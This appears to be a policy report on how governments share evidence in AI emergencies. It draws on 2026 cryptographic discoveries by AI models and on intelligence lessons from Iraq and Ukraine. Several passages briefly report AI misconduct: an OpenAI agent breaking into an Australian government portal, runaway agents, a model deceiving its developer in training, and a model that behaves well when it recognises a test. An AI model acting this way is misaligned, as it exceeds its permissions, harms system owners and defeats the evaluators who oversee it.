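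The real attack needs far more computation than the toy version, because its exponent also depends on k and on constants left out of the formula. CIRG examined the smallest versions of the two standards under assumptions that favoured the attacker, and still found that 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few. That number has 302 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. The best older attacks need vastly less computation and are already far beyond practical reach. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding blocks while n stays fixed at 256, so they do not grow in n, where the new attack gains most. For these reasons, the panel concluded that Anthropic had not broken the standards.

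The panel still expected others to improve the attack soon, and said the key question was whether improvements would make real systems easier to break. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they could support, combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace. The panel wanted NIST to standardise a more varied set of alternatives.

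Anthropic failed to find a better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or a better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. It asked AI developers to publish which attacks they try, which systems withstand them, and how much effort they spend on each.

Outsiders could check these findings quickly. By 2 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, had judged a practical attack to be "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer", as reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026). A day later, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It also called on organisations to speed up their migration, and on cryptographers to re-evaluate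 their projections in light of what AI can now do.

The British agency published a judgement on an American company's discovery before the American standards agency did. It could read the papers without a release marking, a security clearance or an Anthropic account.

### The unpublished weaknesses

On 2 December, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

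The NSA named no company, affected algorithm or finding in its press release or seven-page advisory, according to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026). In the advisory, the agency asks administrators to list every algorithm they use and to flag all elliptic curves except P-384 and P-521. Matishak and Martin point out that the agency did not describe the flagged methods as broken, and that none of them had approval for national security systems. The request therefore may not indicate where the weaknesses lie.

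The advice is weak evidence of how serious the discoveries are, because the government already wanted a faster migration and could have written much of the advisory without hearing from an AI company. In June, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) set out how federal agencies should carry out a speed-up that Trump had just ordered. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

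In a joint statement on Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

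The two companies' plans may be a better clue to the danger than the official wording. Both are bringing forward the migration of their systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Companies don't usually bring forward a large engineering project by years over something they consider trivial. The NCSC, which also knows about at least one discovery, kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The two dates need not reflect different judgements of the risk, because an AI company can probably change its systems more easily than a hospital or an electricity grid can.

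### Who told whom

The two companies told the US government "promptly", in their words. The dates of discovery are secret, so outsiders cannot check this or work out how long officials waited before warning the public. The companies also said they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, told journalists on 3 December that his agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he called the discovery new, valid and unconnected with the lattice results. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms, and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

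This is good evidence that the old intelligence channel can carry an AI finding to an ally, but weaker evidence of joint analysis. Whitehouse's word "valid" might mean that British mathematicians had worked through the discovery themselves, or that they trusted the Americans who had. The date the message reached London is also not public. On 2 December NCSC backed the American advisory and called for urgent action, but it could have done so after reading only the public text. By the next day, the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the risk was serious but not imminent, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

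It is less clear what the other Five Eyes partners knew. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Australian agencies with American and British ones among those urging faster adoption, but the Australians could have joined that public call without a secret briefing. Canada's notice, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026), came out on 5 December. The centre wrote that recent research "could affect" some types of cryptography, which is more tentative than the NSA's statement that the discoveries did affect systems in use. Canada may have known less, or its drafters may only have been more cautious. The centre did not say whether the Americans had briefed it.

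Whitehouse's account covers only Britain, so it does not show whether Washington told New Zealand, France or Japan. Martin's report doesn't mention the UK AI Security Institute. If the NCSC was told of the discovery under a strict need-to-know rule, the institute, which has the government's best model testers, might have learned of it only from the news.

At least one company besides the two that made the discoveries knew more than the public. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, wrote that his firm had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal" and different from the lattice research, YAC News reported. Telling Cloudflare makes sense because it can upgrade millions of websites at once. An ally with a classified line to Washington may not learn of a problem before an American company that can fix it.

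The findings also began as private research. A developer cannot classify its own test results, and Anthropic had just shared the lattice attack with cryptographers it chose. The companies could in principle have told the NCSC directly, unless the government had restricted them. It is not public whether it did, or which part of the information the United States treats as secret.

### A week of mixed messages

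Otto's two articles for the news site CyberScoop show how openness helped the public. On 30 November, with the papers and the panel's assessment available, he reported that the lattice attack was theoretical and posed no present danger. Two days later, with only the NSA's announcement available, he linked it to Anthropic's lattice research. The guess was reasonable, because the NSA had left the connection unclear, but it was wrong. Readers could easily have concluded that the government was worried about the new standards while telling everyone to adopt them.

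Whitehouse corrected that mistake the next day, a service to the public by an ally with access to the secret. He also said that there was no immediate threat, that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and that people should not worry about their bank accounts. He could not support these assurances with evidence. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That was a fair reading of the public evidence, but the most important evidence was secret.

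*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a chaotic week in which even security specialists struggled to judge the threat. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. On Saturday, trying to repair the damage, the companies and the Director of National Intelligence issued coordinated statements, and an unnamed official said people did not need to hoard food.

The alarm came partly from secrecy and partly from rumours, already going round, that AI was close to settling P versus NP, a famous mathematical problem with consequences for encryption. Anthropic's open announcement had not reassured everyone either, and it annoyed many security experts, who thought it overstated the importance of an attack that needs machines nobody has. But a sceptic could test their complaint against the panel's cost estimate, whereas nobody could test the NSA's warning that way.

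On the four questions used for the other cases, the two processes compare as follows.

| Question | Lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who could see the evidence? | Some panel members and the US government beforehand; everyone from 30 November | Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government; the NCSC and Cloudflare received at least a briefing |
| How fast did it move? | 14 days from sharing with the panel to publication; date of discovery not given | Not public, beyond "recent months" and "promptly" |
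| Who had the model and the experts? | Anthropic had the model; cryptographers anywhere could check the result | Anthropic and OpenAI had the models; the government's reviewers are not public |
| What could governments publish or act on? | The papers, a cost estimate and specific advice | A warning and general advice to migrate |

### If each had used the other's method

If Anthropic had given the lattice results only to the NSA, the US government would have been promoting ML-KEM around the world while holding an undisclosed attack on it. The attack is harmless for now, but that would have been hard to believe after a leak. Allies would have had to accept an American assurance about standards that their own hospitals and banks were about to adopt. The encouraging results on unstructured lattices would also have stayed secret.

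Publication lets hostile governments try to improve the attack too. The benefits seem to outweigh that risk because the present version is so far from practical use. The decision would look worse if somebody found a large improvement within months, but cryptographers would then be glad to have had the warning.

Publishing the other weaknesses in full would have been much riskier. When researchers find a bug in a program, they commonly give its maker some weeks or months to fix it before they publish. Here the flaw is in the mathematics, so it can only be fixed by replacing the cryptography wherever it is used. The Canadian centre expects that to take years, and notes that some older equipment cannot be updated. Attackers could have used a published method long before the replacement was finished.

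Secrecy offers only limited protection, though. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read later, and hiding a weakness will not protect those messages once the adversaries find it themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately within a few months, but they have not said whether they found the same weakness. If they did, a third laboratory could probably find it too, and the companies themselves point out that not all laboratories are American. In that case, secrecy would delay adversaries, but perhaps not for long.

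The NSA could have used part of the open method without publishing an attack. CIRG's members had the lattice results for two weeks before the public did, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic says Claude found a new approach to quantum-resistant cryptography problems* (2026), a brief digest based on one source, mentions an invitation-only meeting at MIT. The open process therefore had a closed stage, which apparently did not leak. A few outside cryptographers, including some from allied countries, could have studied the secret weaknesses under a duty of confidentiality and then signed a short public judgement of how serious they were. The government may have consulted outside cryptographers privately, but publishing their names and conclusions would have helped the public more.

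The agencies could also have prevented the worst confusion by saying in one sentence that their warning did not concern the lattice papers. Whitehouse said this a day later and the companies repeated it on Saturday, so by then nobody considered it too sensitive to release.

### A theorem and a misbehaving model

The lattice case makes joint analysis look easier than it would be in most AI emergencies. A theorem does not change, and experts can check it without the model that found it or a record of how the model worked. If the United States had reimposed its June export controls on 30 November, a cryptographer in Singapore could still have read Anthropic's papers. By contrast, an agent that breaks into a water company may behave differently on the next run, and investigators need its logs and the right version of the model to learn why. They need both while the agent is still running, when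 a careful 14-day review would take far too long.

The unpublished weaknesses are closer to an emergency, because they threaten systems in use and the evidence is dangerous to share. But officials said there was no immediate threat, and nobody has reported an attack that used the weaknesses. The case therefore tests whether governments can share a secret and agree on a warning, but not whether they can stop a threat overnight.

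The case most resembles that of a misused model on the question of who else could make the same discovery, which the mathematics cannot answer. Whitehouse's view that criminals would not be able to exploit the weakness depends partly on what the models available to them can do. Testers could give those models the problem and see how far they get, with and without hints. As with an intercepted message, the testers would need the models on a protected network and permission from whoever controls the secret. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards so that their models will not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards will not cover capable models that anyone can download, so an allied team should probably start its tests with such models.

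## Iraq, Ukraine and the limits of shared intelligence

Britain may simply have taken the Americans' word for the secret encryption weaknesses of 2026. But the case for using Five Eyes or NATO in an AI emergency depends on the assumption that allies who share secrets reach better judgements together. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Several allied services shared a great deal of intelligence before the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and reached the same false conclusion. The United States and Britain shared a correct warning before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but some of their allies did not believe it.

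### One defector, almost 100 reports

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies concluded with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because they believed it was making them in mobile factories. Nearly all the evidence for the factories came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb's presidential commission, traces how his story spread.

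A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and passed its notes to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Pentagon that handled human sources. The commission did not name the foreign service, but journalists identified it as Germany's BND. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT circulated almost 100 of his reports. It did not try to establish whether he was truthful, because it saw itself as a "conduit" and thought checking was the analysts' job. His story was consistent and technically plausible, which was all the analysts could check.

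The foreign intelligence service would not let the Americans question Curveball, saying that he refused to speak to them and knew no English. An American who met him once, in May 2000, found that he spoke English very well and seemed to have a hangover.

Britain also received Curveball's reports through a partner service. In 2001 a service that had his reports hosted a meeting where all the participants judged the core of them reliable. The meeting was nominally a joint analysis by several governments, and a CIA memo of December 2002 cited it in his favour. But the participants were mostly assessing the same man's statements, so their agreement added much less evidence than the number of governments suggested.

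The services also shared doubts about Curveball, but less effectively than his reports, which had arrived in writing with official backing. In April 2002 another service that received the reports told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but it was still inclined to believe much of what he said and officially continued to back him. The most serious doubt came privately that autumn, according to a CIA division chief. He said a representative of the service handling Curveball told him over lunch that Curveball might be making it all up, and that the service would deny this if anyone asked.

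The commission could not establish how far up the CIA that doubt went, because the people involved remembered events differently. It found no evidence that anyone told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, before he presented the mobile factories to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. The CIA could not question Curveball until March 2004, a year after the invasion, and formally withdrew his reports that May.

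### Why repetition looked like confirmation

The American estimate of October 2002 attributed its claim about the mobile factories to multiple sources. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports, and two other people had supplied one each. The estimate also drew on a fourth person, whom Defense HUMINT had declared a fabricator five months earlier. The service had sent out a warning about him but never withdrew his report, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise which report it applied to. In *Case Study*, the commission also criticised the short articles the president received each morning, because a "daily drumbeat" of reports seemed to confirm a claim even when they all came from one person.

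A simple calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose analysts initially put the chance that the factories exist at 10%. A defector with the right background would describe them 90% of the time if they exist and 30% of the time if they do not, because some defectors invent stories to win asylum. One such report is therefore three times as likely if the factories are real, so it raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%.

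If five defectors have never met and did not get the story from the same source, each report multiplies the odds by three, raising them from 1:9 to 243:9, or a probability of about 96%. But if one man makes all five reports, the last four are weak evidence that he is honest, since a liar who has told a story once will probably tell it again. Even if an honest man is 5% more likely than a liar to repeat the story each time, the probability reaches only about 29%. An analyst who counts the five reports as independent will put it at 96%.

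Some of the other evidence showed only that Curveball's story was possible. American contractors reproduced the factory design he described and found that it worked, but this did not show that Iraq had built one. Satellite pictures confirmed the location of some buildings but not what went on inside them. At one site they showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used, and analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive them. British assessors began calling the mobile factories "confirmed" in October 2002 after a single report from a new sub-source, although the report was only compatible with Curveball's account and did not confirm it.

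The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reported the commission's finding that Curveball also influenced judgements on subjects about which he claimed no inside knowledge. An ally can also repeat a shared claim in a form that makes it look new. In February 2003, the Office of National Assessments (ONA), which advised Australia's prime minister, wrote that Powell's speech "provides confirmation" that Iraq had the weapons, according to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. Powell's claim about biological weapons rested principally on Curveball, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. ONA gave Iraqi concealment as its reason, so it was not simply counting Curveball twice, but a partner's speech based on shared intelligence was still poor grounds for becoming more certain.

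### The same reports in Ottawa and Canberra

Canada's analysts had largely the same material but reached a different conclusion. Alan Barnes describes their work in the NATO Association of Canada's *An Intelligence Success*. At the end of August 2002, the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, a small office that served the prime minister, led a joint Canadian paper on Iraq's weapons. The analysts judged that any chemical agents or missiles left over from before 1991 could exist only in very small quantities and were probably no longer usable. They saw no convincing sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear or chemical programmes.

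Many American analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein would rebuild his weapons as soon as he could, so they took missing evidence as a sign that he was hiding them well. The Canadians thought he might have suspended his weapons programmes for the time being, so missing evidence could mean there was nothing to find. They also considered what else should have been visible, since a serious nuclear programme would have needed far more equipment than the scattered items the Americans pointed to.

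Barnes stresses that Canadian ministers put no pressure on the analysts. Some officials did, because they feared that disagreeing with Washington would damage the intelligence relationship, and they asked why anyone should prefer a tiny office to the vast American agencies. Sharing intelligence helped the analysts resist, because knowing that many of their counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries had similar reservations made them more confident in their own.

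This is good evidence that analysts with access to the same secrets can reach different judgements, but weaker evidence that the Canadian method was better. Barnes ran the secretariat's Middle East and Africa division at the time, so he is assessing his own office, and the government has released only part of that office's work. The paper was also less sure about biological weapons, the subject on which Curveball did most damage, and analysts could not rule out that Iraq had the smallpox virus. A sceptical office may also have been lucky that scepticism was right in this case.

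Australia provides a second comparison, between two agencies of one government. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The Accuracy of the Assessments*, ONA and the Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO) saw the same intelligence and broadly agreed until mid-September 2002. On 12 September ONA wrote that there was "no firm evidence" of new chemical or biological weapons production. A day later, a compilation meant for public use described Iraq as "highly likely" to have such weapons, and ONA's later papers mostly kept the firmer tone. DIO remained sceptical. In March 2003 it wrote that confirming the mobile factories would require finding the vehicles with their equipment, and that nobody had done so.

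Philip Flood, a former head of ONA who led a separate inquiry, called the intelligence "thin, ambiguous and incomplete". He found no evidence of political influence on either agency, according to The Strategist's *Revisiting the Flood report on the anniversary of the Iraq War* (2023). Flood also judged Australian assessments on the whole more cautious than British and American ones and "closer to the facts", as quoted in the Australian government's PM Transcripts. He was more forgiving than the parliamentary inquiry, but both found DIO the more careful of the two agencies.

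Australia did not hear about every dispute among its partners either. Both agencies told the Australian Parliament that they learned only in January 2003 that American analysts disagreed about whether Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. ONA's liaison officer in Washington had not passed on the details because the matter had not seemed important there.

The uranium story is also the best argument for letting outsiders see the evidence, because the people best able to judge it were outside the group that held it. The story rested on documents about a supposed sale by Niger, which an Italian journalist gave to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. The CIA did not examine them properly for months. *Case Study* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded at once that they were forgeries when it received copies. The letterhead and signatures were wrong, and one document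 mentioned "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Similarly, the British defence intelligence specialists best able to judge a report that seemed to confirm Iraqi production of chemical and biological weapons were not cleared to see it. The Secret Intelligence Service later withdrew the report.

### Ukraine: a correct warning that allies doubted

In the autumn of 2021, American and British intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine. This time their governments set out to tell their allies early. Avril Haines, the US Director of National Intelligence, briefed NATO's Council in Brussels in November, more than three months before the attack.

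The allies received estimates of troop numbers, satellite pictures and an outline of how Russia might attack. Washington and London withheld much of how they knew what President Vladimir Putin was planning, because explaining it could have exposed their sources. The public record does not show exactly what each ally received, but an analyst in Paris or Berlin who had the conclusion without the evidence would have had to decide how far to trust the Americans.

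Many in Europe did not fully trust the American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. In March 2022 General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde that the Americans had been right about the attack. He said French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would do Russia so much harm that it would choose another option. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, was in Kyiv when the invasion began on 24 February and had to leave by road. This suggests that the BND did not expect an attack that day, though it does not show what its analysts had written.

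The intelligence failure over Iraq in 2003 was part of the reason Europeans doubted the correct American warning in 2022 that Russia would invade Ukraine. François Heisbourg, a French security specialist, told The Washington Post later that year that Europeans had thought American intelligence prone to political manipulation.

The allies disagreed mostly about what Putin would do with his troops. Commercial satellites could photograph the troops, but more pictures could not settle that question. The French were also right that the war would do Russia enormous damage, while American officials reportedly expected Kyiv to fall within days, and it did not. Each side was right about part of the analysis, which is a good reason to keep more than one team even when one has much better sources.

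The two governments also published some of their intelligence. In December 2021 American officials released an unclassified document that described plans for up to 175,000 Russian troops. On 22 January 2022 the British Foreign Office said Moscow was considering a Ukrainian politician, Yevhen Murayev, as the leader of a puppet government. Murayev denied it. In February a State Department official said Russia was planning to fake a video of a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. When a reporter asked for evidence, the official said only that the information came from declassified intelligence.

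These releases did not prevent the invasion, and the French and German services apparently remained unconvinced. The releases probably made Russian pretexts less believable, and they gave governments that doubted the forecast a reason to prepare anyway. It is hard to say how much they contributed to the quick agreement on sanctions, because the invasion itself persuaded most people. The release about the troops was easier to assess than the other two, because anyone could compare it with satellite pictures. For an AI emergency, this favours publishing something outsiders can test, such as the address of an attacking server, along with any judgement they have to take on trust.

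### When a partner stops sharing

Barnes describes how the United States gave Canada substantially less intelligence on Iraq in early 2003, after Canada declined to join the invasion. Washington restored the flow several months later, when the weaknesses of its own pre-war intelligence had become more obvious. Canada remained a member of Five Eyes throughout.

The American pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine in 2025 began and ended more quickly. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed the pause on 5 March, days after the two presidents argued publicly in the White House. Washington agreed to lift it on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. The satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had also temporarily suspended Ukrainian accounts in a programme that supplied the company's images. The June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models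 worked in much the same way.

British newspapers reported that Washington had also told allies not to pass American intelligence to Ukraine. The two governments did not confirm this, but originator control would have allowed Washington to impose such a restriction. Ukraine belongs to neither Five Eyes nor NATO, so the episode is better evidence of how fast the United States can stop sharing than of how it would treat Britain or Canada.

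In the other direction, Britain reportedly stopped giving the United States intelligence about boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. CNN, citing anonymous sources, reported on 11 November 2025 that the sharing had stopped more than a month earlier. Britain had previously helped the US Coast Guard find such boats so that it could stop them and arrest the crews. In September the US military began destroying the boats and killing the people on board, and according to CNN, British officials believed that these strikes broke international law. The British decision has not been publicly confirmed. The British government declined to comment on intelligence matters, and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the story false.

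If CNN was right, the case shows that even the closest partner may stop sharing when the recipient changes what it does with the information. An AI institute could face the same problem. Suppose the British institute found a server running a stolen model. It would probably send the address to Washington if it expected an arrest or a request to the hosting company, but it might want legal advice first if it expected a missile strike, or a cyberattack that could also disable a hospital using the same server.

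A better secure line would not have prevented these interruptions, because none of them resulted from a technical failure. A joint team can prepare by ensuring that each government has its own copy of the evidence and agreeing in advance that it may keep using that copy if a partner withdraws. That would be easy to arrange for test logs but much harder for intercepted messages, because their owner will want to keep control of them.

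### From a human source to a model

Analysts of an AI emergency could repeat the Curveball mistake even without a secret source. If the British, Canadian and French institutes each report that a model can take over a water pump, a minister will probably hear three confirmations, even if all three relied on the same log from the model's developer. An error in that log would mislead them all. So would a fault in shared testing software, even if each institute ran its own test. Shared tools make results easier to compare, but they also make it more likely that every team will make the same mistake. The joint tests of 2024 caught a scoring error because the teams had worked separately before they compared results.

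Each finding therefore needs a record of where it came from. It could state which version of the model the team tested, who provided access, whose code ran the test, and whether the team had already seen another government's answer. The record should stay attached when someone summarises the finding for a minister, and so should any later correction. Defense HUMINT issued its warning about the fabricator separately from his report, which stayed in use. An intelligence agency may refuse to identify a source even to close allies, but it could still give each source a neutral number. Readers would then know that reports 4, 9 and 12 came from the same person without learning who it was.

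Keeping teams apart takes time, which is scarce on the first night of an emergency. Two institutes could instead take an hour to write down their provisional judgements, and how sure they are of them, before they speak to each other. The summary should then report any disagreement, since the Canadian analysts found it useful to know that others had doubts, and Powell would surely have wanted to know about the conversation over lunch.

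An AI emergency would differ from the Iraq case in ways that are mostly encouraging. Nobody in Washington could question Curveball at will, and asking him the same thing 1,000 times would have been useless. Testers in several countries can test a model on the same night, change one detail at a time, and publish their method so that others can try it. A false claim about what a model can do should therefore last days or weeks, whereas Curveball's lasted four years.

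That advantage depends on access. Much like the service that handled Curveball, the developer of a closed model controls who may question the only source and can pass on its own account instead. Repeating a test also removes only some kinds of error. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is in a simulation, 1,000 runs will give the same wrong answer, much as 100 reports from Curveball did.

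Analysts can make the same mistake even when they can all examine the evidence. Before the Iraq war, American agencies studied the high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy, and most concluded that they were for enriching uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts could measure the tubes, but most asked whether they could work in a centrifuge, when they should have asked what they were most likely for. Similarly, a test can show that an AI model is able to attack a pump, but testers cannot find out whether anyone intends to use it for that by running the model again. That question is closer to the one that divided the allies over Ukraine.

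## The UK–Canada partnership and the Paris declaration

In most of the cases of 2026, one organisation held the secret evidence, another could test the model, and a third could warn the public. That autumn, governments agreed two texts that could connect such organisations without making an alliance responsible for all the work. On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI institutes and added a route through Five Eyes for sensitive reports. On 9 November nine states and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris that covers rapid alerts about AI incidents.

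### Britain, Canada and Australia

According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, what new risks they pose and how to test them. They will also work on compatible security standards and share lessons on making their societies and economies more resilient. The two institutes remain at the centre of the partnership, but sensitive reporting can go through "appropriate Five Eyes channels".

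The announcement does not define "sensitive" or identify the channels. An intercepted message would qualify, and so probably would a test result that the British institute had classified as SECRET because it described a working attack. The governments may have meant the cyber security agencies as well as the core intelligence-sharing arrangement, since the announcement cites those agencies' joint warning from June.

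This route could save time when the evidence is British or Canadian. If testers in London find the attack themselves, the UK can send the result to Canada without asking an American disclosure official, if the developer's confidentiality terms allow it. A report that draws on an NSA intercept would still need the NSA's consent.

The partnership dates from May 2024. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* presented the original version as part of a growing network of institutes. The 2026 announcement also presents the partnership as building on "our crucial national security partnership". The governments are "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations but have not yet promised either.

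Britain's agreement with Australia, signed in Canberra on 25 May 2026, is closer to an ordinary research agreement. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists information sharing, joint research and support for the institute network. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the institutes will study how models could be used in cyberattacks and that the agreement will "open the door to staff exchanges". Neither account mentions an intelligence channel, although both countries belong to Five Eyes.

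The governments gave no reason for the difference. The omission may be because the Australian institute was still being set up and may have had nobody to receive a secret report. The June export controls and the runaway agents of July also came between the memorandum and the Canadian text, and may have made a secure route seem more urgent.

OpenAI's agent got into the Services Australia portal 24 days after ministers signed the memorandum. British testers could have helped the Australians work out what the agent had been doing, but neither institute could investigate a breach that OpenAI had not reported.

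### Who signed in Paris

President Macron hosted the Paris meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About fifty leaders, executives and researchers took part, many by video. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, which belong to the three channels as follows.

| Signatory | Institute network | Five Eyes | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
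| Bahrain | No | No | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finland | Through the EU's seat | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | No |
| Netherlands | Through the EU's seat | No | Yes |
| Norway | No | No | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

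Other sources give different counts because the declaration stayed open to new signatures. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six states, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but ten companies, including Sakana AI. It also lists four civil society signatories, including AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's organisation, LawZero. The wording differs slightly too, as the Canadian version leaves out verification, which the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include among the urgent needs.

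The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and China did not sign either. Australia, the EU as a body, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea are also absent, so only four of the institute network's ten members signed. The declaration includes two of the companies whose models caused trouble in 2026, but not the US government, which can cut off foreign access to those models.

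### What the signatories promised

The signatories committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They called rapid alert systems essential and said these should build on existing incident-response arrangements, including those for cyber security. They did not say who would run the alert systems or when the systems would start.

Building on cyber security arrangements makes sense for the first night of an emergency. National cyber centres already exchange warnings about attacks, so they could use a familiar channel to share an alert about an AI agent breaking into government websites. Their officials might not know what to do with a report that a model had helped someone make a toxin or had deceived its developer during training. Somebody would have to pass such reports to an AI institute, and the declaration does not assign that job.

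The signatories also saw value in agreeing on how to classify incidents, which could eventually give governments the threshold they now lack for alerting other countries. They want to share information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and about early signs of serious harm, which is broad enough to include near misses. But the Australian breach shows that "serious" is open to interpretation. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, and a company in that position could reasonably argue for or against sending an alert. Even a prompt alert to the signatories would not have gone automatically to the Australian government, because Australia has not signed.

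The institute network's role is evaluation. The signatories recognised that it can help make test methods and results easier to compare and accessible to countries in different regions. They also agreed to publish "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include testing protocols and stress test results. They did not say where sensitive findings should go. Britain and Canada can use the arrangement in their October text, but France and Japan, for example, would need another one.

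Two of the developers' promises directly concern an emergency. They promised to build ways to shut down models within their control, including models in training or internal use. This would help with an agent running on the developer's own servers, as in the Australian case, but not with a model that anyone can download. The developers also agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute before releasing it in September, and this wording would let it do so again.

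The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc. That seems fair, since it sets no penalties and no shared risk limits. Still, a British official could cite it when urgently asking OpenAI for logs. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could matter if a company's staff know about an incident weeks before any government does.

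The signatories left open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. They were probably right not to create one that day, because it would have had no agreed list of incidents to respond to and no American participation. But officials can decide whom to contact and what counts as an incident before anyone decides whether to create another organisation.

### What a mixed design needs

In a mixed design, the civilian institutes do most of the work, and a small cleared group handles whatever is secret. Suppose Canada's signals intelligence agency intercepts a message in which criminals describe using an AI agent to get into hospital booking systems. The agency sends the message to GCHQ over a classified line. The design then depends on a named liaison in GCHQ or its cyber security arm, the NCSC, who knows which tester to call and can be reached at night.

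The British institute's cyber team already works with the NCSC, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, so a liaison at the NCSC would build on an existing relationship. The Canadian equivalent could be placed in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

The liaison then needs at least two security-cleared testers, who can question each other's interpretation and take turns resting, and a room where they can read the message. If the institute has no such room, they can use one of the NCSC's, provided that somebody has arranged access beforehand. Ideally, the room would also contain a copy of the suspect model.

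Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, proposes something similar for European governments. American companies would supply their models to isolated computer clusters inside each country, working through the AI institutes. Grimm thinks updates arriving a couple of weeks after each release would be good enough. That is probably true for everyday government work. But the delay could make the plan fail in an emergency, since the United States cut off foreign access to Fable 5 only three days after its general release.

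If the cleared testers have no copy of the model, they can still get help from their uncleared colleagues. They could mix the method described in the message with 19 other plausible ones and ask the wider team to test all 20. Someone running the tests would learn that hospitals or booking systems were of interest, but not which method the criminals had discussed. The Canadian agency would have to accept that small risk, and the extra tests would take time and computing power. This should work best for finding out whether a model can do something, and less well when the test depends on a single unusual detail.

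The next step is a sanitised version for hospitals and other institutes. Britain and Canada could agree a one-page form in advance, with spaces for the model, the systems at risk, the settings to change and the analysts' confidence. Each country could also name an official to approve the form outside working hours. For a Canadian intercept, Ottawa could let that official decide without a further request. For an American intercept, Washington would have to delegate the same authority, and it has joined neither the partnership nor the declaration.

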